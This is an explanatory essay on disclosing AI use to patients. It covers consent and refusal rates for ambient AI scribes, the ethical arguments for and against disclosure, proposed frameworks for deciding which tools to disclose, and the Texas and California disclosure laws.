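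According to Lawrence and colleagues, Kaiser had standard ways of notifying patients, such as signs or a spoken explanation. A patient who had only a sign would have to notice it, understand it and interrupt the doctor to refuse. Many Kaiser patients probably had more than a sign. AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, which describes the early rollout, mentions posters and a one-page handout but adds that patients consented before the doctor used the scribe.

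Even so, the refusal rate is much lower than the share of patients who are uncomfortable with the scribe. Of the 118 patients who responded to a Kaiser survey after visits with the scribe, two-thirds were comfortable with it, 26% were neutral and 8% felt some discomfort. If those figures hold for Kaiser's patients generally, about 80 in every 1,000 are uncomfortable with the scribe and fewer than 5 refuse it. With only 118 responses, the true share who are uncomfortable could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%, but even 4% is at least eight times the refusal rate.

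Patients at UC Davis Health, another Californian health system, were warier when surveyed in early 2024, before it introduced a scribe. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of the 1,893 respondents expected a scribe to have a good effect on their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected a bad effect. Only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey, and 87% of respondents were over 50, so the 19% is a rough figure. Many patients who expect a scribe to make their visit worse probably let the doctor use it anyway. Some may change their minds once the doctor looks at the computer less, as 47% of Kaiser's respondents felt theirs had.

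*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors, in Britain. Of the 141 who used scribes, 89 (63%) said they routinely obtained consent. The abstract gives the share of patients who declined as 10% or less, but only 79 of those 89 GPs gave that estimate. The other ten did not, so some may see more refusals. All of these figures are doctors' impressions, and doctors may not remember how many patients declined.

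The remaining 37% of GPs who used scribes did not say they routinely asked. One said the scribe was "just a scribing tool", no different from the Dictaphone she had always used for referral letters without asking anyone. The comparison is weak because a doctor dictating a letter records only her own voice, while a scribe also records the patient discussing symptoms or personal matters. Another GP relied on notices around the practice, including on the doors and desks of the consulting rooms. Those would be hard to miss, but patients who objected would have to raise it themselves.

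GPs seem to ask for consent more consistently in an organised trial. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, evaluated a pilot in the English Midlands and observed 16 hours of consultations. Clinicians typically greeted the patient and asked for explicit consent before they started recording. But they were in an official pilot with researchers in the room, which would encourage anyone to follow the procedure. Many British doctors have started using scribes with much less supervision. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 GPs were using one, most often on a colleague's recommendation. They also cite reports that some GPs do not obtain consent adequately.

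Small pilots can make refusal look rarer than it is. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a trial in palliative medicine, two trainee doctors received consent all 21 times they asked for it. Even if 13% of such patients would refuse, 21 in a row would agree about one time in twenty.

### Whom doctors ask

Some doctors avoid mentioning the scribe to patients who they think would mind it. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto in autumn 2024 and shadowed five of them. One doctor usually left the scribe off and didn't mention it at very sensitive appointments with patients who were new to it, to avoid adding to their stress. Some of the NYU clinicians made similar choices, telling Lawrence and colleagues that they had a "gut feeling" about which patients wouldn't like it.

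Leaving the scribe off for patients who seem likely to mind is considerate, but it lowers the reported refusal rate. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients, 10 of whom would refuse if asked. The doctor leaves the scribe off for 20 patients, including 8 of those 10, and asks the other 80. Two refuse, so the clinic reports a refusal rate of 2.5%. It would have been 10% if the doctor had asked everyone.

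Selection may have had less effect at Kaiser, where 63% of the 102 physicians who answered a survey said they used the scribe at every in-person visit. But another 29% said they used it at most visits, so they must have chosen which ones somehow. Because the refusal rate was below 0.5%, even a little selection could change it substantially.

Doctors may also skip the conversation because it takes too long. One of the Toronto doctors, who worked at a rural walk-in clinic, needed two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient. Fifteen of the 17 doctors said introducing the scribe placed some demand on the visit. Several NYU physicians wanted someone else to ask for consent, preferably before the patient reached the exam room.

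### Saying no to a doctor

Patients may also agree because refusing is awkward. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one NYU physician asked. Patients in that study made a similar point, and one suggested that the front desk should ask, so that nobody feels pressured to agree. A drawback of asking there, the same physician pointed out, is that people sometimes agree to forms without reading them.

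In 2026, Kathiramalai and colleagues asked 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic how their clinician's recommendation would affect their willingness to consent. Of the 54 who answered the questions about AI, 19 said a recommendation would make them more likely to consent, 6 said less likely, and 29 said it would make no difference. But people may not be good at predicting this, and a patient may feel more pressure in front of the surgeon than in the waiting room.

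The same survey shows how much the number of patients recorded can depend on whether a clinic treats silence as consent, even if patients' opinions stay the same. Of the 54 patients, 26 said they would be likely or very likely to opt in to the scribe if the clinic asked, 15 were neutral and 13 were unlikely or very unlikely. If neutral patients don't act, a clinic that records only people who opt in would record 26 of them, or 48%. A clinic that records everyone except those who object would record 41, or 76%, even if all 13 reluctant patients objected.

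Saying no is also much harder if the doctor won't go ahead without the scribe, as the Australian patient found when declining Heidi. In the August 2025 survey, 122 of the 141 British GPs who used a scribe used Heidi.

Earlier notice could relieve some of this pressure. At UC Davis, 43% of patients most wanted to hear about the scribe when they made the appointment, while 32% preferred to hear when they reached the exam room. Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients at both points, so that they have time to think before the visit and can still change their minds just before the doctor starts recording. They also recommend using the scribe only for patients who opt in.

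Not everyone wants such a procedure. In the fracture clinic, 28 of 54 patients wanted to be told about the scribe, 13 didn't mind and 13 would rather not be told. That is much weaker support for being told than Pew found for AI note-taking, though such a small sample from one English hospital is a weak basis for comparison. Asked how often they wanted to give consent, 24 chose every time the clinic used the scribe, 12 every visit and 6 only once, while the other 12 preferred that it not use AI at all.

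### What patients agree to

Informed consent depends on the doctor being able to explain what the patient is agreeing to. The walk-in doctor in Toronto couldn't confidently answer when patients asked where their data would be stored and who could see it. The patients who asked tended to have concerns about mental or sexual health. Some of the doctors had received training materials from their clinics, but most had tried one or more products on their own, and their knowledge of how the products worked varied. Huang and colleagues conclude that patients' consent may be procedural without really being informed.

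Training doesn't entirely solve the problem. According to Leiserowitz and colleagues, UC Davis gave doctors information about data security and storage so that they could answer patients' questions. It also required them to watch an 11-minute training video before using the scribe. For *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (2026), Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues later interviewed 25 physicians there, 18 of whom had used the scribe. Some had paid little attention to the video because the tool was so easy to use. One knew that patients had to consent but wasn't sure if there were other policies. These doctors could get nearly every patient's consent and document it correctly, which may matter in lawsuits over recording, without being able to say much about what happens to the audio.

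*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, notes that some patients in emergency departments cannot consent, for example because they are on a breathing tube or too confused to understand the question. It warns that patients who can answer may be told only that they are being recorded, and not how the software processes speech or whether an outside company has access.

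Scribes can also do more than patients expect. Of 216 current users in Derksen's survey who described what they used a scribe for, 20 mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms or suggesting possible diagnoses. Patients in the NYU survey were less comfortable with such uses than with note-taking: 63.1% were comfortable with a scribe that writes routine notes, 42.7% with AI that helps to plan treatment, and 30.1% with AI that helps with diagnosis. A patient who agrees to note-taking has therefore not agreed to these other uses.

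Some patients agree to the scribe and then hold back. When the NYU team asked people in which situations they would censor themselves if a scribe were running, 35.0% said when talking about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. These answers are hypothetical too, and people may be more open with a doctor they trust than they expect. But seven of the 17 Toronto doctors described patients who were selective about what they said with the scribe on. One patient agreed at the start and later asked the doctor to switch it off. Another didn't want a sensitive matter recorded even after the doctor promised to delete it. A clinic that counts refusals only at the start of the visit would miss both patients, as well as anyone who leaves the scribe on but doesn't mention something sensitive, such as their drinking.

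A refusal rate of 0.5% shows that asking permission need not stop a clinic from using a scribe, but for the reasons above, it doesn't show that the other 99.5% of patients understood the scribe and wanted it. Clinics that fear mass refusals if they start asking can take some comfort from the experience of Kaiser and the British GPs. The NYU figures suggest that clinics would get more refusals if they also explained where the data go, though most patients would probably still agree.

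### Tools that patients never see

Patients may not accept other kinds of AI at the same rate. An AI scribe is unusual because it needs the patient in the room. The doctor has to put a phone on the desk, where the patient can see it, and start recording, which is a natural time to ask permission. Patients can also easily see the benefit if the doctor spends less time typing. Software that reads a patient's X-ray or calculates a sepsis score runs without the patient taking part, so there is no similar moment to ask.

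Refusing would also have different consequences. A patient who turns down a scribe gets a typed note, but refusing AI on a scan might mean a missed finding, and refusing a sepsis score might mean a later warning. More people might accept these tools for that reason, as most patients in the Alabama survey said they would for their scans. But the NYU patients were less comfortable with AI in diagnosis than in note-taking, so refusals could also be more common. Refusal rates for scribes can't show which effect is stronger.

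Patients depend even more on the clinician's willingness to tell them about these hidden tools. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 American physicians a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. One would have preferred not to tell patients that AI had helped with a decision, because it might suggest that "I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". The physician wanted to protect patients' trust, and the worry is reasonable, since people in the advertisement experiment rated doctors who used AI in treatment as less competent. This was one physician's view of an imaginary tool, so it doesn't show how common such silence is. But patients would have no reason to ask about a drug recommendation on the doctor's own screen, whereas a doctor who felt the same way about a scribe would still have to explain the phone on the desk.

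## The arguments over whether patients must be told

Whether doctors must tell patients about an AI tool that recommends drugs depends partly on the doctrine of informed consent. It requires doctors to disclose the facts that matter to a patient's decision, which the law calls "material", before the patient agrees to care. Doctors don't have to disclose every detail, and they aren't expected to name the maker of an X-ray machine, for example. The dispute is largely over whether the use of AI is material.

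### What a survey can show about materiality

American states differ on how to decide what doctors must tell patients. Some require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would in the same situation, and others what a reasonable patient would want to know, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. A poll of patients has little bearing on the physician standard, but it could be important evidence under the patient standard, because courts applying that standard ask which facts a reasonable person would find significant when deciding whether to accept a recommended procedure.

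In the medical journal JAMA in July 2025, Michelle Mello and two Stanford colleagues, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu, concluded from surveys that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it. According to Stanford Health Policy, they cite the 63% of adults who said in 2023 that it was "very true" that they wanted to be notified about AI. They also cite surveys in which 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

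Pew's 72% seems to strengthen this case, but the legal test concerns a decision and Pew didn't ask about one. Joan may want to know that software marked her X-ray because she is curious, and still have the X-ray. In the Alabama survey, the 86% of patients who wanted AI that could catch missed diseases and the 90% who wanted to be told must overlap by at least:

86 + 90 − 100 = 76

So at least three-quarters of those patients wanted to be told about a tool they would also accept. Thompson reports that in the November Gallup survey, 56% of 5,330 adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change them. The other 44% didn't say they were comfortable. Some of them might refuse care because of AI, but being uncomfortable with it doesn't mean a patient would refuse.

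The NYU scribe survey comes closer to measuring a decision, because patients were asked whether they would consent. Fewer agreed after the longer explanation, and a likely reason was the company's access to data. Where a recording goes may therefore be more material than the fact that AI wrote the note, and a question about "AI in your healthcare" wouldn't show that.

A fact can also be significant without changing the decision, so the law doesn't require proof that patients would refuse. But a pollster testing materiality should at least ask about accepting care. For example, the pollster could ask half the sample whether they would accept a scan read by a radiologist, and the other half whether they would accept the same scan read by a radiologist using AI. Pew's result on scheduling is even less relevant to materiality, because patients don't accept any treatment by booking an appointment.

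Polls can also give lawmakers a reason to require disclosure. Lawmakers don't have to show that a fact is material before they make clinics disclose it, and they may think it enough that most voters want to know.

### Reasons to tell patients

One argument for disclosure is based on autonomy, the patient's ability to make decisions that fit her own values. Software can have someone else's values built in. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments likely to lengthen a patient's life above those likely to preserve its quality. Hatherley rejects a duty to disclose, but the example shows why others accept one. A patient who would give up some months of life for more comfort has good reason to ask how the software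 ranked her options.

Patients also depend on doctors to tell them their options. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* lists "non-dominance" among the purposes of informed consent, which roughly means that patients shouldn't be at someone else's mercy. It gives the hypothetical example of software that suggests care partly on the basis of hospital costs, and a doctor who accepts the suggestion uncritically. The patient still makes the final choice, but only among the options she hears about. Tiffani Bright, who co-directs an AI research center at Cedars-Sinai, a medical center in Los Angeles, told Avery in *How AI Is Already Shaping Healthcare And What Black Patients Should Know*, "If you don't know it's there, you don't have an option."

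*AI-Enhanced Healthcare* points out that patients may not think to ask about software they don't suspect is being used. Doctors who answer honestly, but only when asked, may therefore leave some patients uninformed. The 37% of Pew's respondents who said no provider had used AI in their care would have little reason to ask about it, even if some of them would object strongly.

Disclosure could also make care safer. According to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, patients who know that AI contributed to their scan are better able to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors. The review warns that such tools can perform worse for children, people with a high body-mass index and people with darker skin if the training data include too few of them. A patient in one of these groups could ask whether anyone has tested the tool on people like her, and reporting a mistake may help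 later patients too.

Platt and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, think the public has already made its preference clear. They wrote that the question is "not whether to notify patients but when and how" (quoted in Healio's *Most patients want to be notified about use of AI during their care*, 2024). That is sensible advice for a clinic that wants to keep its patients' goodwill, but it is incomplete as an ethical argument, because people can want information that nobody has a duty to give them.

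Not all patients want to be told when AI is used in their care. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools is the plumber's own business. Another patient wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

### Hatherley's four objections

Hatherley asks only whether doctors do something wrong if they stay silent. Telling patients could still be kind or wise. The argument covers only decision support tools that don't keep learning after their release. It therefore applies to software that helps read Joan's X-ray, but not to a scribe that records her or a program that drafts her messages.

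Hatherley first considers the argument from risk. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that doctors must sometimes warn patients about cyberattacks, systematic bias, and mismatches between the software's assumptions and the patient's situation. Hatherley replies that attackers who alter medical images mostly want insurance money, and that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, though it has shut down operating theatres and harmed patients. Hatherley also argues that hospitals should fix unreliable tools, give them a very limited role or not use them, and that it would be inconsistent to make doctors disclose the software's biases but not their own.

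The reply about unreliable tools is convincing when a tool is bad, but even a well-tested tool makes some mistakes. Doctors tell patients about the side effects of approved drugs because approval doesn't remove every risk. Hatherley's case against a similar duty for AI holds only if the remaining risk is too small to mention, or no worse than the risk of relying on the doctor alone. That could vary between tools, and it also depends on how doctors respond to them. Critics worry that doctors trust software too readily, while Hatherley cites evidence that experts often reject its advice too readily.

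The second argument, made by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, is that patients have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as a few companies monopolising diagnosis, and so may refuse even AI that only assists a doctor. Hatherley thinks this right is far too broad. People have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers try to control costs, but that doesn't give every patient a right to care outside it. Hospitals might also need to keep a second set of scanners without AI for patients who refuse it.

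A more modest right might avoid these problems. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a patient's refusal to have AI used on her data or in her care and a demand that the hospital provide an alternative. Joan could ask her doctor not to paste her record into an outside company's chatbot, and the doctor could easily agree. Running a ward without software would be much harder. Temsah and colleagues also compare AI to a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing about the trainee, even though the hospital can't promise to do without trainees.

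Hatherley gives four replies to the argument from materiality. The first comes from the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, who observes that doctors already draw on vague memories of lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without listing them for the patient. The second is that preferences alone can't create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. The third is that there is no evidence that people avoid doctors who use AI, as opposed to avoiding AI itself. The fourth is that a reasonable patient wouldn't share an irrational bias against software that performs well.

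The example of the gay doctor is the most serious problem for anyone who argues from Pew's figures. One can answer that AI, unlike the doctor's sexuality, affects the patient's treatment. That is a good answer, but it depends on what AI does to care, and it would be just as good if only 30% of Americans wanted to be told. The claim about evidence is now weaker, because in the 2025 experiment with advertisements for family doctors, people were less willing to book with doctors who used AI. The last reply depends on the software working well for the patient in question, and someone from a group that is rare in the training data may rationally doubt that it does.

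The fourth argument is that patients must be told in order to respect their autonomy. Hatherley replies that a doctor who uses a tool like Watson can still discuss the options with the patient, and that textbooks contain values too. A diabetes textbook may favour strict control of blood sugar over avoiding dangerous lows, and doctors don't tell patients which textbook influenced them. Some software is so opaque that the doctor could only tell a patient "the AI said so", and disclosing its use wouldn't explain its output.

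Hatherley acknowledges that the first of these replies works only if the doctor knows which values the software contains. A doctor who doesn't know them can't correct for them. Hatherley would say that such a doctor shouldn't rely on the tool, which is fair, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor already does.

Hatherley may have been persuaded by each side at different times. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which appears to be Hatherley's thesis, argues that doctors must tell patients when they use AI that recommends treatments. Its reasons include patients' safety, their autonomy and their right to refuse, which Ploug and Holm also defend.

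### Sutures, reference works and too much information

Mello, Char and Xu note that doctors rarely mention other tools besides electrocardiogram readers, such as simple risk calculators and UpToDate, a reference work that summarises medical research. If silence about these is acceptable, silence about AI might be too. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports similar comparisons from focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. One participant, a bioinformatician, asked whether surgeons should need permission for each type of suture, and whether a doctor who looks something up in the middle of the night must disclose it. The participant added that failing to look it up might be the greater danger.

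The suture comparison fits some uses of AI better than others. Surgeons know their sutures well, and few patients have values that would favour one suture over another. Software that finds a drug dose for a doctor to check is similar. Software that suggests a diagnosis the doctor hadn't considered is more like a second doctor, whose involvement patients usually expect to hear about.

The comparison also shows only that doctors should treat similar tools the same way, which they could do by telling patients about the electrocardiogram reader too. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* criticises a related claim, that patients implicitly consent to AI once it is standard practice. It objects that hospitals made AI standard largely through unethical use. That objection assumes that using AI without telling patients was wrong, which is the point in dispute, but it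 does show that custom alone can't settle the matter.

Even people who favour disclosure in principle may worry about the time it takes. One clinician in Ulizio and colleagues' study expected to spend the vast majority of each visit explaining AI. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The doctor says in one sentence that AI will assist, summarises its purpose and limits in 30 seconds, and asks the patient to repeat the main points. Patients who want more detail can follow a link.

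That is reasonable for one tool, but Joan's illness involved at least eight: the phone agent, the no-show score, the pre-visit list, the scribe, the X-ray software, the follow-up scheduler, the sepsis score and the lab message. Explaining them all in this way would take:

8 × 60 seconds = 8 minutes, up to 8 × 90 seconds = 12 minutes

Several staff members would share those minutes over several days, and a label on a message takes no staff time. But if Joan sees eight notices, she may stop reading them, including the one about her X-ray. That risk is a good reason to choose carefully what to tell patients, rather than to tell them nothing.

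Some critics also worry that disclosure lets hospitals avoid responsibility. Hatherley fears that a hospital could use a tool badly, mention it to patients, and then claim to have done its duty. Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London make a similar argument in Bioethics Today. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, such as a surgeon cutting into someone, but it can't make an inaccurate tool accurate, and patients are in no position to check a tool's accuracy.

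A notice at the hospital entrance telling patients about AI wouldn't have improved the sepsis alert in Epic's records system, for example. Clinicians in Ulizio and colleagues' focus groups said that the alert performed poorly for diverse groups of patients and that staff had learned what to click to get past it.

Cohen suggests that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a doctor lacks good reason to believe the AI's recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that a reasonable patient would want to know when this is the case. But they think that a doctor with good reason to believe a tool is faulty can't justify using it by asking for consent. They object to treating disclosure as a substitute for testing, which still leaves hospitals free to tell patients about tools they have tested properly.

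### Telling patients about some tools

Several proposals call for disclosing some AI tools but not others. Mello, Char and Xu would decide by how much physical harm a tool could do and how far patients can act on what they learn, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. They think disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. Even when doctors needn't mention a tool during care, hospitals should be open about their use of AI in general and give patients a role in governing it.

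Both considerations favor telling the patient when a tool could cause serious injury and the patient has a real choice about it. They conflict in the case of Joan's sepsis score. A missed infection could kill her, but there is little she can do from her hospital bed if she is told that software is being used to check for one.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, proposes "proportionate transparency" in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025): the more AI influences a treatment decision, the greater the doctor's duty to explain it. Gerke thinks current informed consent doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases, although few courts have considered the question. A duty may arise if the patient asks about AI, or if its role is material to a decision about surgery or treatment.

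These approaches can give different answers about the same tool. An ordinary scribe has little influence on treatment, so under Gerke's principle the doctor has only a weak reason to mention it. The reason is stronger under Mello, Char and Xu's framework, because the patient can easily refuse the scribe. If the scribe also recommends orders, as Epic's does, Gerke's principle would call for a fuller explanation too.

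Another framework, which Rose co-wrote and explained to Kusterbeck, separates telling patients about an AI tool from asking for their consent. What it requires depends on whether the tool acts on its own, whether it would change the care plan, and how much clinical risk it adds. Patients may not need to hear about a tool that changes nothing in their care. The framework calls for formal informed consent if a tool makes decisions without a human or would significantly change treatment.

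Once a hospital has shown that its AI tools are safe, effective and fair, Spector-Bagdady and London would distinguish them by the kind of choice involved. A patient can decide whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before seeing a therapist, so asking for consent makes sense. A sepsis alert is part of how the hospital runs, and usually neither the patient nor the clinician can opt out of it.

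### The framework and Pew's six tasks

The table below gives rough ratings of Pew's tasks on the two considerations in Mello, Char and Xu's framework, so that the framework can be compared with public opinion. Each rating is for an ordinary version of the task, in which a clinician or clerk remains responsible for the result.

| Use of AI | Possible physical harm | What a patient could do if told | Want to be told (Pew) |
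|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze medical scans | High | Ask how sure the radiologist is, or get a second opinion | 81% |
| Make a diagnosis | High | Question it, or get a second opinion | 81% |
| Explain lab results | Moderate | Phone about anything that seems wrong | 80% |
| Take notes | Low to moderate | Refuse or pause the scribe, or check the note | 72% |
| Order refills | Moderate | Check the drug and dose | 64% |
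| Schedule an appointment | Usually low | Very little, unless a voice agent answers | 56% |

The framework matches public opinion on diagnosis and on AI that marks possible findings on a scan. It also largely matches on lab results, where a wrong explanation could delay treatment and a patient who knows AI was used can question it. Note-taking ranks fourth in Pew's results, but patients have more control over it than over the other tasks, so the framework gives more reason to disclose it than its rank suggests.

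The framework gives a clinic little reason to tell Joan that it uses AI for scheduling, since a calendar program is unlikely to injure her and she would probably book the same appointment if she knew about it. Yet 56% of adults say clinics should tell patients about this use. There is more reason to tell her about a voice agent, since she could ask for a person instead. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* also supports disclosure in proportion to materiality, and it recommends telling patients whenever an automated system interacts with them directly.

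It is harder to decide whether patients should be told when AI handles refills. Mello, Char and Xu wrote about tools with human oversight because autonomous AI was rare in healthcare. Six months later, Utah announced the Doctronic pilot of AI prescription renewals, which covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. If the software later renews drugs without a doctor's approval, an error could reach a patient before any clinician sees it. People who told Pew they didn't need to be told about AI in refills may have been picturing a program that only passes an order to the pharmacy.

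The largest disagreement may be over tools that patients can't refuse. Software that puts Joan's X-ray further down the queue could delay her diagnosis, but she could do almost nothing about it, which weakens the framework's case for telling her. Pew's respondents wanted to be told about AI that analyzes scans, and Pew made no exception for cases where they couldn't act on the information. How much patients can do also depends partly on the hospital. One clinician in Ulizio and colleagues' study couldn't think of a way to turn some models off. If a hospital buys software that can't be turned off, its patients can do less about it, and the hospital then seems to have less reason to tell them.

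That would be an odd result for the 63% of Americans who want more say over AI in their care. A hospital could avoid it by considering what choice it could reasonably offer patients before considering how much they have now. Mello, Char and Xu call for patients to help govern AI, which would give some patients a voice in that decision but wouldn't by itself let Joan know whether AI was used on her own X-ray.

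### How hospitals have argued the question

Hospitals are still debating disclosure. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, September 2026) presented a debate between the chief health information officer of the Boston hospital system Mass General Brigham, the chief executive of the company K Health, and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, a federal health research agency.

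A year earlier, two industry figures gave TechTarget different views on AI-drafted messages. Bill Fera, a physician and a principal at the consultancy Deloitte, supported "100% disclosure". Fera thought every interaction should begin with a statement that AI is involved, because otherwise patients could come to distrust the technology broadly. Tom Gillette, chief information officer at Mount Sinai Medical Center, stressed that the software produces only a draft, which the doctor edits and sends, so the decisions and the voice remain the doctor's. Gillette's point supports treating the message as the doctor's own work, but less so if the doctor changes almost nothing.

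UC San Diego Health's AI committee weighed similar points when the health system began using Epic's tool to draft replies to patients. Members pointed out that clinicians already use other shortcuts to write their notes, and that mentioning AI might worry people. They still decided to tell patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* Their label states that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that a named physician reviewed and edited it, but it doesn't use the words "artificial intelligence".

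## What laws and courts require

UC San Diego Health labels its AI-drafted messages by choice. California's law on AI-written messages to patients doesn't apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, and San Diego's labels state that a physician has done so. Elsewhere, what a clinic must tell patients depends mostly on the state, and then on what the software does.

### Federal law

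No federal law generally requires doctors to tell patients that they use AI. HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of medical records, lets a clinic share information for treatment and its own operations without the patient's permission. That includes sharing it with a software company that has signed a contract to protect the data.

One federal rule requires vendors of certified electronic records to provide "model cards", which describe how the algorithm in a decision support tool was built and tested. The cards are for the people who use the software, not for patients. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that the federal office for health information technology has proposed dropping this requirement, though the office had not made a final decision by July.

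Most duties to tell patients about AI therefore come from the states. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes them as leading the regulation of AI in healthcare. According to Manatt Health, 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI and health between January and about July 2026, out of more than 280 bills. Many of these laws concern chatbots or insurers. Only seven, from six states, concern the use of AI in clinical care, and most of those are about mental health.

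### Texas

Texas has two overlapping laws. The broader, House Bill 149, took effect in January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), it applies when AI is "used in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must tell the patient or her representative by the day care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The disclosure must be conspicuous and in plain language, even if the use of AI is obvious. It can be a link to a web page, but the provider may not use a "dark pattern", a design that tricks or steers people.

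Lawyers and doctors have described differently when Texas law requires disclosure. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* reads the law as covering "virtually any AI system" used in care. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes it as covering care in which the patient "interacts with" AI. Joan interacts with a phone agent but not with the software that marks her X-ray, so the first reading would require much more disclosure than the second.

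The confusion comes from how the legislature drafted the law. Instead of specifying what a provider must tell a patient, the subsection on healthcare uses the disclosure from an earlier subsection on government agencies, which must tell people that they are "interacting with an artificial intelligence system". That wording would be odd for a sepsis score that runs while Joan sleeps, because she isn't interacting with it, and this gives the medical association's position some support.

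But the healthcare subsection shares only the disclosure with the agency rule, and sets its own deadline and trigger. The agency rule applies to systems "intended to interact with consumers", but for healthcare the legislature instead wrote "used in relation to". The law firm's reading, that using AI in a patient's care triggers the duty whether or not the patient interacts with it, therefore fits the text better. A court could still adopt the narrower reading, but a clinic that mentions only its interactive tools is taking a risk.

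Even on the broader reading, HB 149 doesn't require much. A clear sentence about AI in the paperwork for a first visit might be enough. The provider doesn't have to name the tool, explain what it does or let the patient refuse it. It's also somewhat unclear whether a provider that adopts a new tool must give a new notice. If Joan received a notice in January and her clinic bought a new tool in June, the clinic could argue that it had already told her by the day her care began, and she could reply that the X-ray in June was a new service.

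Patients can't sue under HB 149. The state attorney general enforces it, and must first give the provider 60 days to fix the problem. A provider who fixes it in time and documents the fix avoids a penalty. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the provider could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it couldn't, and up to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues. If the attorney general recommends it, a licensing agency can then suspend the provider's license or add a penalty of up to $100,000. The law doesn't specify whether telling a patient late counts as fixing the failure to tell her on time, which could change the penalty by at least $68,000 per violation.

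The other Texas law, *S.B. No. 1188*, is older and narrower. It has been in force since September 2025 and applies to practitioners who use AI "for diagnostic purposes", which include getting a recommendation on a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's medical record. They must disclose this use to their patients and review any records the AI creates.

The Texas Medical Association points out that SB 1188 sets no form or deadline for the disclosure. The law puts the duty on the practitioner who uses the software. For Joan's X-ray, that is the radiologist, whom she will probably never meet. The radiologist could add a line to the report, or the hospital could mention the software in its paperwork, but the law doesn't make clear whether either would be enough.

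Penalties under SB 1188 go up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. They can reach $250,000 if the provider knowingly used health information for financial gain. A licensing agency can also suspend or revoke the license of someone who breaks the law three or more times.

### California and Utah

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers messages and calls, but not AI in care generally. It applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a communication "pertaining to patient clinical information", meaning information about the patient's health. The communication must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. The position of the statement depends on the medium:

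| Communication | Where the AI statement goes |
|---|---|
| Letter or email | Prominently at the beginning |
| Online chat | On display throughout |
| Phone call or other audio | Spoken at the start and at the end |
| Video | On display throughout |

Scheduling, billing and other clerical matters don't count as clinical information. Under this law, a phone agent therefore needs a statement if it advises Joan about her cough, but not if it only books her appointment.

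The largest exception is for AI-generated communications that were "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's doctor or change the message. A clinic can avoid the label by having a nurse read each draft, which gives it a reason to check messages before sending them. But the exception also means that ordinary AI-drafted messages, like those patients judged in the Duke experiment, carry no label unless the clinic chooses to add one.

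The case for the exception is that a reviewed message is the clinician's own, as Mount Sinai's Tom Gillette argued. That depends on how carefully clinicians review. A doctor who glances at a draft and clicks "send" has arguably read and reviewed it, and the patient can't tell this from a careful check. California's AB 3030 sets no fines of its own. The state's medical boards handle violations by physicians, while clinics and hospitals face the usual enforcement against licensed facilities.

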